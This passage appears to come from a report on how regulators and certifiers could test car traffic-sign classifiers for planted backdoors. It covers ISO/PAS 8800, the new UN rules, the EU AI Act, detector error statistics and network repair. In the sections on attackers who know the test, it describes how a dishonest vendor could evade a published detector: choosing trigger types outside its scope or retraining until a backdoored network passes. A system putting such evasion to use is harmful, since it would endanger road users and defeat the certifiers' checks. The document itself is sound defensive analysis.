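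A detector's error rates don't help either, because they are shares of networks, and converting them into failures per hour requires knowing how often attackers plant backdoors and how often they use them.

ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that the system meets them. It allows a criterion such as "no sticker covering less than 10% of the sign's area may cause more than 5% of stop signs to be misread", but it doesn't specify either percentage.

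Neither standard is law, but both carry weight in approvals because several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), the UK representative cites examples covering brakes, steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. He adds that the UN had no framework for assessing AI within such systems.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

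In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which is also voluntary, to address the safety side of this problem. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The British Standards Institution's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* focuses on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that help a manufacturer argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Its scope includes the trained model inside the car.

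Clauses 8, 11 and 12 matter most for a backdoor test. Clause 11 concerns data, so data audits would fit there. Clause 12 concerns verification and validation of the AI system, so tests of the finished network would fit there. Clause 8 concerns assurance arguments, the structured cases that link a safety claim to its evidence, and this is where the manufacturer has to explain what the results prove.

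Explaining how the evidence supports a claim can reveal a weak test. Suppose a manufacturer claims that nobody has planted a sticker backdoor in its classifier, and reports as evidence that independent people relabelled 3,000 random training images and found no suspicious labels. This shows with 95% confidence that tampered labels make up less than about 0.1% of the set. But an attacker can plant a patch backdoor in GTSRB by tampering with about that share of the labels, so the evidence does not support the claim.

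The manufacturer could add a search for small triggers. It would then have to report how many planted backdoors the search found in comparable networks and how many clean networks it wrongly flagged. It should also list the triggers that the search can't find, such as warps or stickers that work on only one kind of sign. An assessor can follow this argument and dispute a specific point in it, which is harder if the manufacturer states only that the network passed.

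The framework helps organise such evidence, but the assessor must still judge how much is enough. She also needs to combine the framework with a cybersecurity analysis because the claim concerns an attacker.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules cover systems that perform the entire driving task, so they don't apply to an assistant that only displays traffic signs.

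According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, countries can apply the Global Technical Regulation through self-certification or national type approval. UN Regulation 185 contains the same technical requirements for countries that recognise each other's type approvals.

Despite the vote, Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of them object.

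The global regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also monitor vehicles after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft. A safety case is a set of claims, arguments and evidence, much like the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800.

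A prescribed error rate for a backdoor detector would be an unusual addition to the draft UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation includes a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

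A certifier can ask about poisoned data by challenging any gap in the safety case, but she has less to cite if the manufacturer considers its evidence sufficient. Driving tests probably won't settle the disagreement, because the test route won't contain the backdoor's trigger.

Monitoring can catch an attack only after it has happened. If a car's classifier mistakes one stop sign for a speed-limit sign, investigators will probably suspect dirt or poor light first. The manufacturer would need to store the camera image and check whether a sticker had caused the error. Even then, the manufacturer would have to examine the network to learn whether the weakness was planted.

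In September 2026, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that had no specific provisions for assessing them. The UK and its approval authority also presented initial ideas for approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A technical service could then audit a supplier's system once instead of repeating the audit for every car model. According to their paper, responsibility could become unclear and companies might withhold information. Both problems would affect a backdoor test, which depends on knowing who trained the network and which images they used.

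### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

This requirement would cover a labelling contractor who changes labels and a vendor who supplies a backdoored model for further training. It does not specify a detector, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A provider might comply by controlling its data sources and auditing a sample of the data, without searching the finished network for triggers.

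Car makers don't have to follow Article 15 directly, however. The reason lies in the way the Act classifies products:

1. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and that product needs a third-party assessment.
2. Annex I lists these laws in two sections. The regulations on vehicle type approval and vehicle safety are in Section B.
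3. For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) of the 2024 text disapplies most of the Act, including Article 15.

Calling driver assistance simply "high-risk" is misleading. A network that controls emergency braking may well be a high-risk system under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, but this classification doesn't impose the Act's usual high-risk duties on its manufacturer. An assistant that only displays signs might not even qualify as a safety component. Annex III also lists AI used as a safety component in managing "road traffic", but that entry covers traffic infrastructure, not the perception system of an individual car.

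The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The exemption matters more to a car maker than the new dates, because if it still applies when those duties begin, Article 15 won't bind the car maker directly. Anyone relying on the exemption should check Article 2(2) in the consolidated Act.

Article 15 can still affect cars through vehicle law. Articles 107 and 109 oblige the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Such rules could be added to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval for fully automated driving systems. The duty to take the requirements "into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, so it could require a provenance audit, a test of the finished network or merely a risk assessment that includes data poisoning.

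### What regulators are drafting

In March 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they did so because authorities and technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. WP.29 set up the group, whose first task was to review existing standards and write guidance on good practice.

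Countries disagreed about how far UN rules on AI should go. During the first discussion in November 2024, the United States called a full UN framework for AI premature. OICA, the car makers' association, opposed requirements beyond existing general AI laws. When WP.29 created the group, the EU insisted that the group's work should not stop countries from drafting binding rules later.

The group has since compiled a catalogue of 23 AI risks, including data poisoning. It lists documents relevant to each risk, among them ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulated Automotive Safety Systems* also identifies insufficient documentation and traceability as a risk throughout a system's life. Better records would help an auditor find out who could have changed a label. The group plans to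 submit its reference document to WP.29 in June 2027, but such guidance does not bind manufacturers.

Japan has raised a further difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Such a model may have no list of traffic-sign classes, so Neural Cleanse and similar tests would need to search for something else, such as a sticker that makes the car fail to brake.

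In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system modelled on the existing ones for safety and cyber security. Auditors would check how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes. The proposal is meant to avoid test procedures for specific AI products and new approvals for model updates. An auditor could examine who has permission to edit the training labels, but a company could deploy a retrained network without a certifier searching it for a backdoor trigger.

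## Whether a detector can serve as a pass/fail criterion

Approval authorities under UN Regulation 155 can choose their own criteria, so one could adopt a backdoor detector as a pass/fail criterion if it could write a workable rule. The rule would need a stated scope, known error rates, results that other laboratories can reproduce and a defined consequence of failure.

The scope defines which networks and triggers the test covers. For example, it might cover traffic-sign classifiers and opaque stickers that hide up to 10% of a sign and activate a backdoor on every kind of sign. A manufacturer could not then cite a pass as evidence that a classifier has no backdoor triggered by warps or invisible patterns.

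The error rates have to come from networks like the one under test, and few such rates have been published. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of published defences had been tested on handwritten digits or the small CIFAR-10 pictures, and only about 20% on a large collection of photographs. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, defences varied substantially in effectiveness depending on the setup. They also criticise how little researchers report about defences when no attack has taken place, which a certifier needs to know to estimate false alarms.

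Two laboratories also have to reach the same verdict on the same network. Trigger inversion starts from a random pattern and needs careful tuning, so its result can change from run to run. If a borderline network fails in 30% of runs, two laboratories that each run the test once will disagree 42% of the time. The rule has to specify the software version, the settings, the number of runs and how to combine their results. Several laboratories could check whether the rule produces consistent verdicts by testing the same sealed set of networks and comparing results.

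Finally, the rule has to specify what happens to a network that fails, and that depends on how likely a failing network is to have a backdoor.

### What a flag and a pass mean

Suppose 1 network in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Among a million networks, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 900 | 100 |
| **Clean** | 49,950 | 949,050 |

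Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged networks have a backdoor, or 1.8%. Among the networks that pass, about 1 in 9,500 has one.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of backdoored networks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged network has a backdoor is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The share $\pi$ matters a great deal, and nobody knows it. Researchers are not currently finding hidden triggers in the wild, so 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. With the same detector, other shares give these results:

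| Backdoored before the test | Backdoored among flagged networks | Backdoored among passed networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 95,000 |

If 1 in 1,000 networks has a backdoor, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% before half of the networks it flagged had one. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence when there is already a reason for suspicion, such as an unknown labelling contractor.

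### An attacker who knows the test

The figure of 1 in 9,500 holds only if real attackers use the same mix of triggers as the trials that produced the 90% detection rate. Suppose nine-tenths of the trial networks had sticker triggers and the rest had warping triggers. If the test caught every network with a sticker trigger but flagged those with warping triggers no more often than clean networks, its average detection rate would be a little over 90%. But if real attackers used only warping triggers, a network that passed would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the same as before the test.

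In the face-recognition experiment with physical triggers, Neural Cleanse found most of the backdoors triggered by dot stickers but none of those triggered by tattoos. An attacker who had read the results would therefore choose a tattoo. A certifier should report a detection rate for each type of trigger and base her conclusions on the lowest rate within the test's scope.

Berghoff and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the defence, as cryptographers do. This assumption is realistic for a certification test because manufacturers need to know the rules. But according to Abad and colleagues, researchers almost never test their defences against attackers who know about them.

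A dishonest vendor can also run the published detector himself and deliver a backdoored network that passes. If the detector misses each backdoored network with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, he needs to train only 22 for a 90% chance that at least one passes. The certifier can make this harder by publishing the method but keeping her photographs and the random starting patterns secret, since a network that passed his test might still fail hers. This doesn't help if he has chosen a type of trigger that the method can't find.

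### Who trains 300 clean models

To limit false alarms, a certifier has to run the detector on clean reference models. If its true false-alarm rate is $f$, the probability of no alarms on $n$ independent models is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean models tested without an alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
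|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector raises an alarm on even one clean model, the certifier needs about 470 clean models, rather than about 300, to support a 1% limit on the false alarm rate. She can avoid this by deciding beforehand to set the threshold at the highest score among her 300 models. The 1% limit then holds automatically, but one unusual clean model could push the threshold so high that the test misses many backdoors.

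She also needs backdoored models to measure the detection rate. If the test finds the backdoor in each of 29 models with the same type of trigger, she can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of such backdoors. Ten types of trigger would require 290 backdoored models.

Training 300 reference models is feasible for a small GTSRB classifier. The reference models for the certified backdoor detector took 39 seconds each to train, so 300 would take a little over three hours. But they used few training images, and a production network takes much longer to train. If one training run occupies a computing cluster for a week, 300 runs would occupy it for almost six years.

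The reference models must also be the same kind as the submitted network. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors still worked well after a change of network design or image source, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. If the manufacturer changes its training recipe, the old reference models may no longer be suitable.

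Another difficulty is that the networks may not be independent of one another. Reese and colleagues note that networks fine-tuned from one source model tend to have similar weights. Three hundred networks that all start from the same downloaded model may share its peculiarities, including any backdoor.

The manufacturer is the obvious choice to train the reference models because it has the data, the training procedure and the computers. But it benefits from a high threshold, and could raise it by choosing settings that give the reference models high scores. A technical service is more independent but usually lacks all three resources. A public institute could build a shared collection of models, as NIST did for TrojAI, but those models might not match a particular manufacturer's network.

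A joint industry project is another possibility. *Trustworthy autonomy*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes Safe AI Engineering, a three-year German project that DLR helps coordinate, with 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million. The partners want to standardise training and validation data so that others can use the data independently of the original system, and they intend their results to help approval authorities. DLR does not list backdoor reference models among the project's aims, but a project of this kind would have much of the data and expertise to build them.

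A reasonable compromise would be for the manufacturer to train the 300 models on images the certifier trusts, with random seeds she chooses. She could then train 20 more herself with the same recipe and compare the scores. If her models' scores were clearly lower, she would have reason to reject the manufacturer's threshold.

### A mandatory gate

The strictest option is to refuse approval to every network that the detector flags. Berghoff and colleagues compare approval of an AI system to a driving test, which enforces a certain standard without guaranteeing that a person will always obey the rules. A pass/fail criterion would also treat all manufacturers alike and stop attackers who merely copy a published attack.

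However, in the example above the test would reject about 55 clean networks for every backdoored one, and a skilled attacker could choose a trigger that it misses. The burden would therefore fall mostly on honest manufacturers.

A supporter could reply that a network with a dangerous weakness should fail even if nobody planted it. Some automotive researchers treat planted and unplanted weaknesses alike as faults to find. In *AGNES*, Dhonthi Ramesh Babu, Eiermann and colleagues (2024) present a tool meant to detect both in image classifiers. In one of their examples, an attacker has linked a yellow sticker to the stop sign. In the other, biased training data makes a network read any sign against a rural background as "animal crossing".

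This reply is convincing if the certifier can demonstrate the weakness with a printed sticker on real signs, but much less so if the detector reports only an unusual score. A pass/fail criterion is therefore easier to defend if it limits the measured effect of a sticker rather than a detector's score.

### A screening test

A flag could instead start an investigation. In the example, about 51 of every 1,000 submitted networks would need investigating, and on average about one of those 51 would have a backdoor. Investigators could use methods that are too slow to run on every network, such as searching all pairs of source and target classes, trying the trigger on reference models and relabelling the images in the suspected target class.

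A follow-up test can greatly increase the chance that a flagged network has a backdoor. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, 24% of the networks that fail both tests have a backdoor, compared with 1.8% of those that fail the first. However, the combined detection rate falls to 81%. The errors of similar detectors are unlikely to be independent, since the TrojAI study of false alarms found clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged. It therefore makes more sense to follow trigger inversion with a label audit than with another form of trigger inversion.

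The main weakness of screening is that nobody investigates the backdoored networks that pass. Investigators may also become careless if nearly every alarm is false. The certifier can partly address both problems by secretly adding networks with known backdoors to the queue, to measure how many the detector misses and how many the investigators wrongly clear. Like any trial, this covers only the triggers she thinks to plant.

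Screening also needs a rule for investigations that neither prove tampering nor rule it out. Without one, the manufacturer will ask for approval and the certifier will hesitate to give it.

### One item in an assurance argument

The detector's result could also be one piece of evidence among several. Reese and colleagues recommend that a certification body or a dedicated team test AI models before critical use, but they say no single safeguard is enough. They would combine testing with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, runtime filters and monitoring.

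Suppose a network passes both the detector and a label audit that misses tampering 5% of the time. If the two tests err independently, the odds of a backdoor fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190,000. But the label audit can't detect an attack that leaves every label correct, and if the trigger is also outside the detector's scope, passing both tests doesn't lower the odds of such an attack.

Independent sensors limit the harm from a backdoor that both tests miss. A stored map may show a stop sign at the junction even if the camera network reads "speed limit". Berghoff and colleagues suggest running several AI systems in parallel and switching to a safe state if they disagree. They advise using different kinds of model trained on separately collected data. Two networks trained on the same tampered images could both learn the backdoor, and a second camera would see the same sticker as the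 first.

Assessors have some experience with such arguments. In the German project safe.trAIn, partners built an obstacle-detection system for a driverless regional train, and the inspection company TÜV NORD assessed a trial safety case for it. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the approach seems suitable in principle but that the project had to apply it more thoroughly, especially in proving that safety measures worked as claimed. The assessment involved less checking against fixed rules and more individual expert judgement than an assessment of conventional software.

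That reliance on judgement is also the strongest reason to object to this option. Two experts can reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and a manufacturer can obscure a bad detector result with pages of favourable documents. To prevent this, the authority could require every argument to include certain items and to state in advance which results would disprove the manufacturer's claim. A sticker shown to breach the limit should count as such a result, however good the provenance records are.

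The three options can work together, with a different consequence for each result:

| Result of the test | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A reconstructed sticker makes the network misread more real signs than the limit allows | No approval until the manufacturer has repaired or replaced the network |
| Suspicious score, but no sticker that works on real signs | Investigation with other methods |
| No alarm | A pass that counts as evidence only for the triggers within the test's scope |

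### Repairing a network that failed

A manufacturer whose network fails will probably try to repair it before starting again. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Deep Neural Networks via Strategic Retraining* (2022), Dhonthi, Hahn and Hashemi, working at Audi and the University of Twente, tested a repair method on traffic signs. The method starts from the triggers that Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) reconstructs for suspicious internal units.

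1. Add each reconstructed trigger to clean images and count how many images the network wrongly assigns to each class.
2. Select the classes that receive the most wrong answers, for example 15 of the 43.
3. Take the triggered images behind those wrong answers, give them their correct labels, mix them with clean images and retrain the network.
4. Run ABS again. Repeat the process until it finds nothing or accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit.

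The researchers trained three GTSRB networks of different sizes on clean images and three on data in which 20% of the images had a yellow patch and the label "stop". With a lenient setting, ABS found suspicious units in all six, so a criterion that failed any network with a suspicious unit would have failed all three clean ones. The triggers ABS reconstructed for the clean networks made them misread 67% to 76% of images.

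After one round of retraining that focused on 15 classes, ABS found no suspicious units in five of the six networks, and the sixth needed a second round. When the retraining covered all 43 classes, every network still had suspicious units after one round. Weakening their connections alone didn't eliminate the suspicious units either.

Dhonthi and colleagues also compared their method with the repair from Neural Cleanse on a network like the one in the original Neural Cleanse experiment:

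| | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97.27% | 96.45% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 94.25% | 19.18% | 0.78 |
| Strategic retraining | 95.77% | 5.38% | 0.93 |

The last column applies TrojAI's measure of a successful repair to these results. If $S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ the accuracy on clean images, then

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

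Neural Cleanse had reported a much better result for its own repair, with a remaining attack success rate of only 0.1%. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because Dhonthi and colleagues define attack success using reconstructed triggers instead of the attacker's original. A certification rule would have to specify how to measure attack success before two laboratories could compare their results for a repair.

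Fidelity is useful for comparing repair methods but unsuitable as the only limit for approval. If a backdoor originally worked every time, a repair that leaves it working on 7% of signs without reducing accuracy scores 0.93. So does a repair that removes the backdoor completely but loses 7% of the classifier's accuracy. The certifier should set separate limits for the backdoor's success rate and the loss of accuracy. She also can't calculate the true fidelity, because she has only a reconstruction of the trigger, whereas NIST knew the planted triggers.

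For clean networks, TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, so fidelity measures only how much accuracy the repair preserves. Preserving accuracy matters because most flagged networks may be clean. In a TrojAI test on street signs, a simple pruning method left clean networks with only 51% accuracy. A method from the research institute SRI left clean networks with 98% accuracy and backdoored ones with 96%, and it reduced attack success to 7%. Reese and colleagues give the SRI method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

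However, SRI's method corrects the network's internal activations for each incoming image, by comparing them with those for 300 reference images, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. A car would have to run this correction for every sign it reads, and the certifier would have to test the network and the correction together. SRI also trained the method on 288 street-sign networks, half of them with patch triggers, so the result may not extend to other types of trigger.

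### Retesting after a repair

Unchanged overall accuracy doesn't prove that a repair was harmless. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired GTSRB networks using trusted images equal to 5% of the training set and compared each class's accuracy before and after. The table shows four repairs of a network with a BadNets trigger, averaged over three attempts.

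| Repair method | Attack success after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Largest loss in any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining on clean images | 1.9% | +0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Fine-Pruning (removes units that clean images rarely activate, then retrains) | 0.0% | +0.9 points | 10.7 points |
| D3 (moves the weights away from their backdoored values) | 0.0% | +0.4 points | 17.2 points |
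| I-BAU (trains against computed triggers) | 0.0% | −1.0 points | 29.4 points |

If all 43 classes are equally common, a loss of 29.4 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, and gains in other classes can offset that. With another type of trigger, the I-BAU repair raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points while one class lost 25. The worst losses were mostly outside the backdoor's target class, and different repairs often harmed different classes. The certifier therefore has to repeat the accuracy test for every class and limit the loss in each.

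A clean rescan isn't enough either. Strategic retraining stops when ABS finds nothing, so the repaired network will pass ABS even if it still has backdoors that ABS can't find. ABS missed several backdoors in other researchers' tests. The certifier should use at least one detector that wasn't used in the repair, as well as new photographs. The Audi and Twente researchers, for example, retrained their networks on the benchmark's test images, so those images could no longer serve as an independent test.

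She should also limit the number of attempts. NIST let TrojAI teams submit detectors about every 12 hours and kept a separate holdout set, because repeated feedback lets teams tune their detectors to the test set. A manufacturer that resubmits a network often enough could also tune it to the test, even without bad intentions.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* warns that a very low attack success rate doesn't prove that a repair has removed the backdoor, because an attacker may be able to reactivate what remains.

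According to the 2024 paper, this is especially important because developers often train repaired models further for new tasks. Reese and colleagues likewise call complete removal an unsolved problem. If an investigation has confirmed tampering, it is safer to discard the network and train a new one on audited data. Repair is more suitable for natural weaknesses, because there is no planted trigger whose remnants an attacker could exploit.

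Any approval must cover the exact compressed model and hardware that ship in the car, because the test results may not hold for another version.

### From a classifier to a vehicle

Most of the evidence on traffic signs comes from classifiers that receive one cropped picture and choose from a fixed list. Cars also use object detectors, which must first find the signs, and networks that combine images from several cameras. Error rates measured on classifiers may not carry over to these systems.

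A trigger could make an object detector overlook a pedestrian or report one who isn't there, rather than assign a wrong class. A search for a sticker that makes the network classify every sign as "speed limit" would find neither kind of trigger. If a network takes input from several cameras, the same sticker can appear from different angles at once, so a search for one fixed patch may not reproduce it.

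Detection is still possible in some of these systems. Trigger inversion achieved ROC-AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two TrojAI rounds on object detection, while a method based on weight statistics reached 0.75 in one such round. But Reese and colleagues report that adapting a technique to a new domain took the teams significant work. A certifier would also need to train new reference models, which takes longer for a large camera network than for a small classifier.

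The attack success rate also doesn't directly measure how often the car will drive dangerously. A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches. If its software acts only on the majority of the readings, a sticker that makes the network misread 30% of the pictures may not change what the car does, while one that makes it misread 95% probably will. A vehicle-level test should therefore count how often the car takes the wrong action, such as driving past a stop sign, as well as how many pictures it misreads.

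The Safe AI Engineering project is working toward such tests. According to DLR, the partners are using pedestrian recognition as their example and will test their methods in three stages, from static scenes to complex moving traffic. A backdoor test could follow the same stages, starting with a parked car's camera pointed at a sign with a sticker on it and later moving to a test track with the whole braking system running. The test's error rates would have to be measured again at each stage.
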